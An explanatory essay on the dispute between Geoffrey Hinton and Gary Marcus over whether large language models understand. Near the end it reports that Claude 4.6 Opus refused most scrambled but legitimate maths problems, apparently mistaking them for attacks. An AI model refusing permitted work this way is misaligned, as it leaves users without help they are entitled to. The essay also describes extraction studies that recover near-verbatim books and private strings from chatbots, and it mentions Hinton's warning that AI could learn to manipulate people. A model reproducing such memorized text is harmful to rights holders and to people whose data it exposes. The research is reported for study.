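# The dispute between Gary Marcus and Geoffrey Hinton over whether large language models understand

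## Who Hinton and Marcus are, and how their dispute unfolded

Geoffrey Hinton and Gary Marcus disagree about whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understand what they write. Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, says they do. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, says their understanding is superficial at best. Since October 2023 the two have argued in interviews, essays and posts on X, often rudely and mostly without addressing each other's arguments. They agree more about the risks of AI than their tone suggests.

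Hinton, born in London in 1947, studied psychology before turning to AI, and spent most of his career at the University of Toronto. He studies artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For decades few colleagues expected much of them. The journalist Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, admits to missing the power of the approach at the time and wonders whether Hinton saw it. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made back-propagation, a training method explained below, widely known. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network by a margin that set off the present AI boom. Google bought their company the next year, and Hinton worked there until May 2023, when he left to speak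 freely about the dangers of AI.

Marcus is professor emeritus at New York University and studied how children learn before he worked on AI. His doctoral supervisor was the psychologist Steven Pinker, and his early research examined how children learn the past tense of verbs, including why they go through a phase of saying "goed". In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he described understanding the mind as his first love. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) argued that standard neural networks have trouble with universal rules, which hold for every case, including cases absent from a network's training data. *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis, centers on "deep understanding", meaning comprehension that is based on models of time, space, causality, objects and people and supports reliable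 reasoning.

Their dispute predates chatbots, and in 2023 Marcus said it had lasted thirty years. Marcus wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or search, while Hinton has long held that networks can learn what they need without these additions.

### How a large language model learns

An LLM is a neural network that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers attached to the connections between its units. In 2023 Hinton estimated that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections.

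The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. If the training text contains "Mary had a little lamb", the network receives the first four words and has to predict the fifth. Developers usually measure the error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which is about 3.9 if the network gives "lamb" a probability of 2% and about 0.1 if it gives 90%. Back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The training software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next token. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, and usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. To write, a finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

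After training, a language model has its weights but no file of the training text that it can open. Yet models can sometimes reproduce long passages of that text. Hinton and Marcus describe these facts very differently, and much of their dispute comes from that difference.

### October 2023: *60 Minutes*

On 8 October 2023, CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview in which Scott Pelley asked Hinton whether AI systems can understand and whether they are intelligent. Hinton said yes to both, and added that they have experiences in the same sense as people do. He thought they probably weren't conscious yet, because they lacked much self-awareness, but that they would be in time. He answered the objection that chatbots merely predict the next word by saying that predicting it really well requires understanding.

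Marcus replied with a column in which he inserted his own comments into the interview transcript, as though he had been in the studio. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, then used the same format in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, which reproduces Marcus's insertions and adds Downes's retorts.

The column is friendlier than anything that came later. Marcus first salutes Hinton for speaking out, then sharply disagrees that machines smarter than people are close, that current ones understand, or that they are intelligent. His main evidence is that current systems make up facts and get simple inferences wrong. He also thinks Hinton contradicts himself, since it is hard to see how a system could have experiences in the same sense as people without being conscious. Downes defends Hinton by arguing that having experiences in the same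 sense doesn't mean having the same experiences. Hinton had also tied his denial of consciousness to self-awareness in particular ("in that sense"), so the contradiction is smaller than Marcus made it.

Much of Marcus's irritation in the column is with Pelley, who showed a chatbot succeeding at a reasoning problem and none failing. That complaint was fair, but Marcus also overreached. *60 Minutes* had given Google's chatbot Bard the six words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn" and asked it for a story. Marcus recognised the line, which people often attribute to Hemingway, and cited it as a perfect example of parroting. As Downes pointed out, the six words were the prompt, not the story Bard wrote from them.

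Marcus mostly wrote "agree" about AI's dangers. He shared Hinton's view that nobody fully knows how trained networks work and that no path guarantees safety, though he worried more about people misusing AI than about machines taking over. Hinton seems never to have answered the column, but later that month he brought up Marcus by name onstage in Toronto.

### February 2024: the Toronto clip

The remark reached a wide audience only on 5 February 2024, when a clip of the talk circulated on X. In the clip, Hinton defends LLMs over their false statements, which are usually called hallucinations. He prefers "confabulations", a psychologist's term for false statements people make with no intent to deceive. He says people confabulate constantly and gives Marcus as an example. According to Hinton, Marcus claims that neural nets don't understand anything, but he "doesn't understand how they work"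 and is making up an account of them. Hinton argues that the nets can't be pasting together text from the web, because they store weights and no text.

Marcus did not enjoy Hinton's lecture joke. He replied at length the same day in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, after reading on X that Hinton had "savaged" and "destroyed" him. He denied ever saying that networks literally store their training text. He had used the word "pastiche" as an analogy, meaning that an LLM recombines pieces of its training text, often in paraphrase. As proof he quoted a podcast with the journalist Ezra Klein, but the quotation only partly supports him. In it he says that the process is a little more complicated than cutting and pasting, but then adds that, to a first approximation, cutting and pasting is what the system does. Hinton's account of Marcus's view was crude, but it had some basis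 in what Marcus had said.

Marcus also wrote to Hinton directly on X that the models' understanding "is at best superficial", and noted in the essay that Hinton had not yet replied. The tone had been courteous the previous October, but now Marcus called Hinton condescending and out of touch.

One of Marcus's complaints concerned Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun also doubted that LLMs understand much. He and Hinton had argued about it in public on 25 November 2023, and Hinton had been polite. Marcus believed that Hinton knew LeCun, an eminent colleague, held the same position and left him out to make Marcus look isolated. Marcus called this "deeply unscholarly". But by Marcus's own account the Toronto talk took place in October, so Hinton could not have been ignoring an argument that LeCun put to him a month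 later. Marcus can still complain about Hinton's manners, because LeCun's general scepticism was public well before that autumn and Hinton did choose to mock the outsider.

Downes (2024) returned to the subject the next day, telling readers to listen to the clip for themselves because, he said, Marcus had left key sentences out of his transcript. The charge looks overstated. In Downes's fuller quotation, Hinton says the nets are storing weights "and generating things", and those last three words are the only substantive addition to Marcus's version. They matter somewhat, since Hinton's point was that a model produces text afresh. But they do appear in a footnote to Marcus's essay, where he says the contrast between storing and generating falls somewhere between a false dichotomy and misdirection. It is unclear whether the footnote was there when Downes read the essay.

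The transcript has a worse fault, which Downes doesn't mention. Marcus quotes Hinton as attributing to him the sentence "Neural nets don't really understand anything, they read on the web", which makes no sense as it stands. Some words are evidently missing, presumably the accusation of pastiche that Hinton goes on to deny.

Hinton let the matter rest, but Marcus returned to it a couple of days later in *Further Trouble in Hinton City*. He gave more examples and worded his claim more carefully, saying that the models "effectively" store things in the sense that someone can easily reconstruct them, much as a picture can be reconstructed from a compressed JPEG file. That May, Google's search AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Marcus opened his commentary on the episode, *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs really work*, with the Toronto quotation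 and allowed that Hinton was "partly right, partly wrong". He wrote that the nets do store weights but also memorize some texts.

### October 2024: the Nobel Prizes

On 8 October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield. The next day, it awarded half of the chemistry prize to David Baker for designing new proteins and the other half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Fortune (2024) used the occasion to repeat a warning Hinton had given on *60 Minutes* that AI systems would learn to manipulate people. Marcus wrote about who deserved the credit.

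In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus called Hinton a leading and original figure who had persisted when his research was out of favour. But he read the physics citation as a reward for inventing back-propagation, and objected that Hinton hadn't invented it. He relied on the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, who credits Paul Werbos's 1974 Harvard thesis with the modern method and David Parker with rediscovering it in 1982. He also cited the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who identifies even earlier forerunners in his history of the field.

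Marcus was right that Hinton did not invent back-propagation, but wrong that the prize was for it. The official citation honours "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" and names no algorithm. The academy's press release singles out Hinton's work on the Boltzmann machine, a network from the 1980s that uses tools from statistical physics to learn the typical features of its data. This partly answers Marcus's other question, which was what the work had done for physics, although borrowing from physics is not the same as advancing it. Hinton himself did not claim to have invented back-propagation, and in a 2018 book of interviews he told the writer Martin Ford that press reports crediting him with it were wrong.

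Towards the end of the essay, Marcus wrote that Hinton had made machine learning popular but had "too often bullied" people who worked outside his tradition, and had ridiculed the neurosymbolic approach in particular. Marcus found Hassabis more open-minded. He called the award for AlphaFold a "slam dunk" and, as far as he could tell, the first Nobel Prize for neurosymbolic AI. He considered AlphaFold 2 neurosymbolic because it places a custom-built neural network inside a good deal of conventional software for searching and combining information.

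That description is accurate enough, but the label is debatable. Conventional programs do search the databases for related proteins, but a neural network that DeepMind trained end to end performs the widely admired step of turning those search results into a three-dimensional structure. An admirer of Hinton could therefore claim the same prize for the other side. Hinton doesn't appear to have responded.

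### 2025 and 2026: from regurgitation to consciousness

Direct exchanges between the two seem to have been few in 2025, and none is as well documented as those of the years before and after. Each man addressed his own audience. In May, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus was still recommending neurosymbolic AI and calling the industry's focus on LLMs a waste of resources. In October, Hinton explained neural networks to lay listeners on the comedian Jon Stewart's podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025).

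On 11 May 2026, Hinton addressed Marcus directly on X. He believed Marcus had said that the models "JUST" regurgitate their training data (the capitals are Hinton's), and he wrote, "That IS stupid." As evidence he quoted Marcus, "It gloms on to different clusters of text. That is all." These quotations come from an aggregator's copy of the post, traeai's *Geoffrey Hinton's Response to Gary Marcus* (2026). The post was plainly part of an ongoing argument, and the stress on "IS" suggests that Marcus had objected to the word "stupid", but it is uncertain what Marcus had written just before.

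The origin of the sentence about clusters is also unclear, though the idea is certainly Marcus's. His December 2022 essay *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute* described GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in similar terms. The model had written that the compact size of churros, a fried pastry, made them good for precise surgery. Marcus argued that it roughly groups churros with other small things, such as forceps, and cannot tell which statements about small things apply to which. The essay does not contain the "gloms" sentence, and it credits the model with paraphrase and fluency, which is more than regurgitation. Hinton's quotation is still fair criticism, because Marcus ended a description with "That is all" and can't easily object when an opponent reads him as saying "just".

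Hinton and Marcus also disagreed in 2026 about self-play, the method DeepMind's AlphaZero used to learn Go and chess by playing against itself. traeai's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an index of posts by and about him, lists one in which Marcus doubts Hinton's suggestion that AI can keep improving this way. Unlike the open-ended real world, a game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

By the end of May Hinton was speaking of AI systems as beings. MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) covers a lecture he gave on May 26. Within a week, Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026) reported his view that AI systems would soon be much smarter than people. In early June he went further, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, "I believe they're already conscious" (Big Technology, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). Kantrowitz recalled the Google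 engineer Blake Lemoine, who had made similar claims about a chatbot four years earlier and was fired.

Hinton's new position is simpler than his 2023 one, because he no longer has to explain how a system can have experiences without being conscious. But the claim is far stronger, and part of his case for it in the interview was an explanation of why people reject it. According to a description of the video that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he placed AI after Copernicus and Darwin as the next blow to humanity's belief that it is special. He also called the "stochastic parrot" view, that LLMs string likely words together without grasping their meaning, "complete nonsense". People may well resist the idea of conscious machines out of vanity, but that wouldn't show that the machines are conscious.

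Marcus replied within days that Hinton's view made very little sense. He wrote that he had already published his rebuttal, in response to the biologist Richard Dawkins, and needed only to change the name. He reprinted the passage with a blank for "well-known senior figure". In it, he argued that consciousness is a matter of internal states, and that an LLM's talk about itself is mimicry and not a report of any such state. Similar outputs, he wrote, don't show that similar processes produced them, and here the processes differ greatly. A person builds a mental model from experience of the world, while an LLM "effectively memorizes the entire internet".

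Marcus also cited Pope Leo XIV, who had written a few days earlier that true comprehension comes from experience and not from approximating text. Marcus himself argued that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings, and that Hinton "should know better."

The argument from mimicry is a good reason to distrust a chatbot that claims to be conscious, since it would probably have learned to talk that way whether or not the claim was true. But the argument doesn't establish that the chatbot isn't conscious. Marcus partly acknowledged this gap by promising to explain in another essay why researchers' findings of internal "emotion" states in LLMs had not persuaded him. Hinton does not seem to have replied.

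## The arguments for and against understanding

Hinton thinks that an LLM processes a sentence in much the same way a person does, and that this process is all there is to understanding. Marcus thinks that the models approximate the results of understanding by drawing on a vast amount of text, and that their mistakes show they don't understand.

### Hinton's case

The argument starts from the task developers train the models to do, which is to predict the next word. This is easy to do badly. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton described a program that keeps a big table of common phrases. When it sees "fish and", it looks up what usually follows and offers "chips". He believes that people who dismiss LLMs as mere statistics have this table in mind. But a table can't predict the next word really well, because most sentences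 are new. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 possible ten-word sequences. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the trillions of words in a training set.

Hinton argues that a system can't predict the next word really well unless it understands what the writer is saying. If the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, a system that hasn't understood the question will predict that word badly. He concludes that training a network to predict forces it to understand.

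In Hinton's account of understanding, the meaning of a word in a neural network is a large set of active features. "Cat" activates features for being animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox, and "dog" activates many of the same ones. Training teaches the network which features to give each word and how to combine the features of the preceding words to predict those of the next. In a January 2026 lecture summarised by the website Stellar Moments, Hinton compared words to Lego blocks that have thousands of dimensions and can change shape. An ambiguous word has several rough shapes, and its neighbours determine which one it takes. Understanding a sentence means adjusting the shapes of all the words until they fit together, and Hinton said that this structure is understanding in a talk summarised by another site, Teamday.

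Hinton thinks people choose words in the same way as LLMs. He told Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* in 2023 that a writer choosing the next word is "just an auto-complete device", because the choice draws on more or less everything the writer has learned. The abstract of his Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol describes LLMs as by far the best model we have of how people understand language.

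### The family-trees network

Hinton traces today's models to a tiny network from the mid-1980s, small enough for him to see what it had learned. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), he invented two families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Together they give 104 facts about twelve relationships, such as father, wife and niece. One fact is that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. Many of the facts follow from others. In *Learning to predict the next word*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, Hinton gives the example that if Colin's father is James and his mother is Victoria, then James's wife is Victoria.

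The network receives a person and a relationship and outputs the person who completes the fact. It has one input unit for each person and one for each relationship, so nothing in the input reveals that Colin is young or English. The 24 person units feed a group of six units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Signals then pass through layers of 12 and six units to 24 output units, one per person. Because only six units represent the 24 people, the network works best when those units encode features that people share.

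Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three.

The six units that described people were easy to interpret. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with medium activity for the middle one, and a third tracked which branch of the family a person belonged to. Nobody had given the network these features. None of the six encoded sex, probably because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, which one of the relationship units did encode.

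The features matter because they interact. Hinton called these interactions micro-inferences. In his example, if the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, the answer is somebody old. A few such inferences can narrow 24 candidates to the right one.

Simple word association can't explain the network's success. During training, the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct output but had appeared with others, so a program that relied on direct correlations would have favored those other answers. Still, the test covered only four facts, and the network does considerably worse when many more facts are left out of its training.

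Hinton was also more careful with the word "understand" in 1986. He suggested just listing the people for whom a unit is active, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means. He now answers yes to those questions. The experiment shows that prediction can produce meaningful features, but it doesn't show that having such features amounts to understanding, which Hinton chose not to claim in 1986.

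### A riddle and a trillion connections

In the *60 Minutes* interview, Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle of his own. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 replied that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones could be left to fade. The riddle is a good test because the solver has to work out what will happen to each room if nobody does anything, and the exact wording was unlikely to be in the training text. But one correct answer doesn't show how GPT-4 would have handled variations of the riddle.

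In the same interview, Hinton compared the roughly one trillion connections in the biggest chatbots with the 100 trillion in a human brain. He said that a chatbot knows far more than any person, so it probably has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. In the column that Downes reproduced, Marcus objected that the two kinds of connection aren't comparable, because a brain has more than a thousand types of neuron and it matters which types a connection joins.

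Hinton's later remarks weaken the comparison further. He told Mounk that a person lives for about two billion seconds and has plenty of connections, while an LLM has to fit trillions of examples into relatively few. The two are therefore solving different problems. A person learns far more from each example. The chatbot stores more knowledge per connection, but that does not show that it understands what it stores.

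The comparison also fits poorly with Hinton's claim, quoted by Stellar Moments from another lecture, that LLMs understand what they say "pretty much the same way we do". *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which described the family-trees network, said that its learning procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Hinton told Mounk that how closely the two kinds of learning resemble each other is still a "huge open question". His claim must therefore be that brains and LLMs end up with similar features, however they acquire them.

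### Marcus's case

Marcus starts from a more demanding standard. In his answer to the Toronto clip, he quoted the passage of *Rebooting AI* in which he and Davis set out what deep understanding would take. They argue that developers should begin with systems that can represent basic frameworks such as time and causality. These systems must be able to abstract, build complex meanings out of simpler ones, and keep track of individuals, such as two characters in a story who share a name. The systems also need ways to reason with uncertain and incomplete knowledge, and connections to perception, manipulation and language, from which to build "rich cognitive models of the world". The last step is a learning system that adds to all this as a child does.

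This is both a method for building a machine and a standard for judging one. Marcus and Davis would build in at the start much of what Hinton expects a network to learn, but an LLM that had acquired a sound grasp of causality from text would meet their standard without following their method. Marcus says LLMs haven't acquired one. He grants that "understanding" has no perfect definition and that one might credit the models with "some shallow level" of it.

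Marcus's main evidence is the unreliability of LLMs. In the *60 Minutes* column he cited a chatbot's answer that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. The familiar riddle compares a pound of each, but anyone who knows what a pound is should be able to answer the altered version. Marcus also argued that a system that understood its own statements would be able to check them. In 2024 he called LLMs "constitutionally unable to fact check", which was too strong. Today's chatbots can look things up and correct themselves, though they need outside tools and don't always succeed.

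Marcus's other main argument, which he later used against machine consciousness, is that similar outputs don't show similar mechanisms. He developed it in February 2026 with Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour, and the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in a letter to *Nature* called *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They were replying to an essay in which Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the letter, describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't mean they could reason about people.

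Their more direct evidence comes from comparing how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same conclusion using different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was explicit in the input.

This is good evidence that LLMs don't judge sources as people do, and it counts against the claim that they understand in "pretty much the same way". It's weaker evidence that they don't understand, since a system could understand something in a way that no human does. The pigeon evidence is also ambiguous, because a bird that recognises people in new photographs may well have a modest concept of a person.

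### Whether good prediction requires understanding

When Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that predicting the next word requires understanding, Marcus replied, "False". He wrote that a program with a large enough database could do a "half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and repeating what came next. He said he could do the same with a big enough database of Ancient Greek without understanding the language. He added that LLMs do more than look things up.

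Hinton could accept all of this, because his argument is about really good prediction, not the half-decent kind. Marcus's example also doesn't explain how a program would find the "most similar" sentence, which is most of the difficulty. Noam Chomsky's sentences "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" differ by one word, but in the first somebody else does the pleasing and in the second John does. A program that matched them by their words would get this wrong. To find a sentence with a similar meaning, it would have to represent who is doing what, which is part of understanding. According to Stellar Moments, Hinton says that Chomsky thought LLMs couldn't tell the two sentences apart, and that chatbots do it perfectly.

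But Hinton moves too quickly from what ideal prediction would require to what actual models have. Training rewards anything that reduces prediction error. Understanding reduces it, but so does memorizing a passage or learning a rule of thumb that usually works. A model can therefore improve for years through a mixture of all three. Hinton has given a good reason to expect some understanding in a good predictor, but his argument can't be used to determine how much.

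Hinton could inspect the inside of the family-trees network, but he mostly can't do that with an LLM. He therefore has to infer understanding largely from its performance, an inference Marcus distrusts.

### Whether storing weights rules out pastiche

Hinton answers the charge of pastiche by pointing out that LLMs store weights and no text. This is true, but his conclusion doesn't follow. On Hinton's own view, the brain stores memories in the strengths of its connections, and people can still recite poems. Storing only weights doesn't prevent a model from reproducing its training text, and models sometimes do.

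Marcus's conclusion doesn't follow either. A model's ability to recite some passages doesn't show that it assembles everything else from fragments. People who know a few poems by heart can still write their own letters. The family-trees network could not have copied the facts it completed, because they were absent from its training. It had learned something about how families work, at least within the families it was trained on.

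Understanding and pastiche are therefore compatible, and a model may rely on both within a single answer. The claims "they don't store text" and "it's cutting and pasting" are both too simple. Researchers would need to measure how much of a model's output comes from understanding and how much from pastiche.

### Whether human confabulation excuses the machine's

Marcus's favourite example of a confabulation is ChatGPT's claim, made with complete confidence and no source, that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He guessed that the model had confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus wrote that he had never met a person who would make up something so outlandish, except as a joke. People forget where they put their car keys, but they rarely invent things entirely unless they have certain mental disorders. He also argued that different mechanisms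 can cause similar errors, so human mistakes don't show that the machine's mistakes have the same cause.

In the Toronto clip, Hinton's only example of a human who confabulates was Marcus, a joke that did little to support his argument. In later lectures he has used a more serious example, from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser compared the Watergate testimony of John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, with the White House tapes, which Dean hadn't known about when he testified. Stellar Moments reports Hinton as saying that Dean described meetings that never took place and attributed remarks to the wrong people, although he was trying to tell the truth. Hinton's explanation is that brains and neural networks both generate plausible memories from their connection strengths rather than storing them like files, and that the details become less accurate as the event recedes.

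Dean's case is a good answer to the claim that people rarely make things up wholesale, since he described a meeting that never happened. It also shows that someone can confabulate about a subject and still understand it, because Dean clearly understood what a cover-up was. Marcus therefore can't treat a false statement as proof that a model understands nothing.

But Dean had worked in that White House and was reconstructing events he had lived through, while ChatGPT had no memories of Marcus's household to distort. Most people in its position would have said they didn't know whether he kept chickens, so the comparison with people supports Hinton's argument least here. The comparison also doesn't make ChatGPT's errors any less of a problem for its users. Hinton doesn't seem to have addressed the Henrietta example in particular.

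### Which disagreements are about words

At the end of Hinton's October 2023 lecture in Toronto, an undergraduate named Shalev Lifshitz debated him on whether ChatGPT truly understands anything. Lifshitz remained undecided and said it depended on the definition of "understanding", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023).

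Hinton uses "understanding" for a process in which a system gives words features that fit together and predict what comes next. A system can do this more or less well and still make silly mistakes. Marcus reserves deep understanding for a model of the world that supports reliable reasoning. One can consistently accept both Hinton's definition and Marcus's list of failures, and Marcus comes close to doing so with his phrase "some shallow level". In a 2023 survey of the wider debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute suggested that there may be distinct modes of understanding with different strengths and limitations.

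An agreed definition wouldn't end the dispute, because the two men's views also lead to different predictions. If Hinton is right, better prediction should bring better reasoning, and a model that can solve a problem should usually still solve it when someone changes the names, the numbers or an irrelevant detail. If Marcus is right, such changes should keep causing failures until developers build in explicit symbols or world models, however much text they add. Inside the networks, researchers should find larger versions of the family-trees units if Hinton is right, with features that represent the subject matter and interact to produce the answer, but mostly remembered fragments and loose associations if Marcus is.

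Hinton claims both that large language models understand and that they understand as people do, and the second claim needs separate evidence. A model might have good internal features for time and causality and still reason as no human does, in which case only the first claim would be true. To support the second, researchers would have to find that models and people succeed and fail on the same problems, and for similar reasons.

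## What experiments and results show about understanding

### Reproducing the training text

Hinton answered the charge of pastiche by saying that neural nets store no text. Researchers can test this by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it writes the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) count a passage as extractable if the model reproduces the rest exactly while picking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 consecutive tokens, or about 25 words.

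The researchers mostly tested models whose training set, an 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile, is public. The largest, with six billion weights, could reproduce at least 1% of it. That figure leaves out passages, such as number sequences and stock phrases, that a model trained on other data could also complete. Bigger models memorized more. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a tenfold increase in size raised the share reproduced by 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data, but often did so when it occurred hundreds of times. They also reproduced more when given longer prompts. The largest model completed 33% of the sample after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one.

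Some deployed chatbots can reproduce most of a book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that another model had memorized heavily.

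Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that a model memorized some complex passages after seeing them only once. Some of these passages seemed to vanish during training and then came back without the model seeing them again, so they must have remained in the weights.

Hinton is wrong on this point. If someone can extract most of a novel from a model's weights, the weights store the novel in any useful sense of the word.

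Marcus also describes a looser kind of copying, which he calls "partial regurgitation". In his example, a Reddit joke suggested mixing 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue into pizza sauce for a little extra tackiness, and Google's AI suggested adding about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue for more tackiness. He compares this to a student who plagiarizes by changing a few words. A test for exact matches would miss this kind of copying, but newer tests allow for small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had practically no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five edits.

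The glue example is better evidence about comprehension than about memorization. The model presented a joke as cooking advice, but the joke was probably in its prompt, because Google's AI answers summarise pages that its search engine has just found.

These results don't show that models only memorize. LLMs don't have room to memorize the entire internet, though Marcus has written that they effectively do. At two bytes per weight, the six-billion-weight model takes up about 12 gigabytes, roughly a seventieth of the size of The Pile. To predict the text it can't store, it needs patterns that hold across many passages. A model has to memorize a phone number to predict it, because the number can't be worked out from anything else. But grammar turns up in endless new combinations, so learning its rules takes far less space than storing every example.

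### The reversal curse

In 2023 GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities and their parents. It identified the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but identified the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. The researchers counted a question as correct if GPT-4 answered it correctly at least once in ten tries. Some of the failures may have been refusals, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals.

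In a cleaner experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When they gave it a description and asked for the name, it was right 97% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, its accuracy on the same kind of question was zero, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

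The cause is probably the way models are trained. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes a model more likely to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after the words that precede it, but doesn't make it more likely to predict "Tom Cruise" after a question about Pfeiffer's son.

This is some of the best evidence for Marcus's view, because anyone who understood the sentence would know that it was about both people. But GPT-4 reversed the fact correctly when the sentence was in its prompt, so it had the necessary logic. It lacked a way to turn a sentence from training into a fact it could use starting from either person.

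Newer models do much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and looked at those each model could complete in their original context. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could generate reasoning before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the original ones for any of the models, so the models had stored the link between the two names but had difficulty recalling it.

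The underlying weakness remains, though. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a test with 100 randomly matched couples. A model trained on the facts in one direction scored zero in the other, and specially designed extra training data raised its score only to nearly 50%. Large models may avoid this failure partly because most well-known facts appear online in both orders. That would explain why they now pass reversal tests without learning from a single sentence as a person does.

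### Altered questions

A model that solves a maths problem may have reasoned its way to the answer or remembered it, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. One way to check is to change the question. Marcus has relied on this kind of test for decades. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers. They could handle new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to output a 1 in the last place. He argues that LLMs have the same problem on a larger scale, working well near their training data and breaking down far from it. He also expects small changes to a question to affect their answers, and wrote in 2024 that trivial perturbations wouldn't have such effects on a system with deep understanding.

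*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 90% of a set of school maths problems when it worked step by step. Swapping a modest number of letters in the problems, which would barely slow most readers, lowered that to 70%.

Later models are more robust to changes in a problem's text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, a hard American contest for high-school students, and altered the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For instance, they reversed the letters in each word, wove two problems together, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. They told the model which change they had made. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but almost entirely because it refused to answer, possibly because its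 safety training led it to treat the scrambled text as an attack.

Models with downloadable weights did far worse, with average losses of up to 54% and some scores of zero. Mathematical ability only partly explains these failures, because models process text as tokens rather than letters, and scrambling a word breaks it into tokens that the model has seldom seen together. All the models did fairly well on the changes that came closest to testing comprehension, which redefined words so that "most" meant "least".

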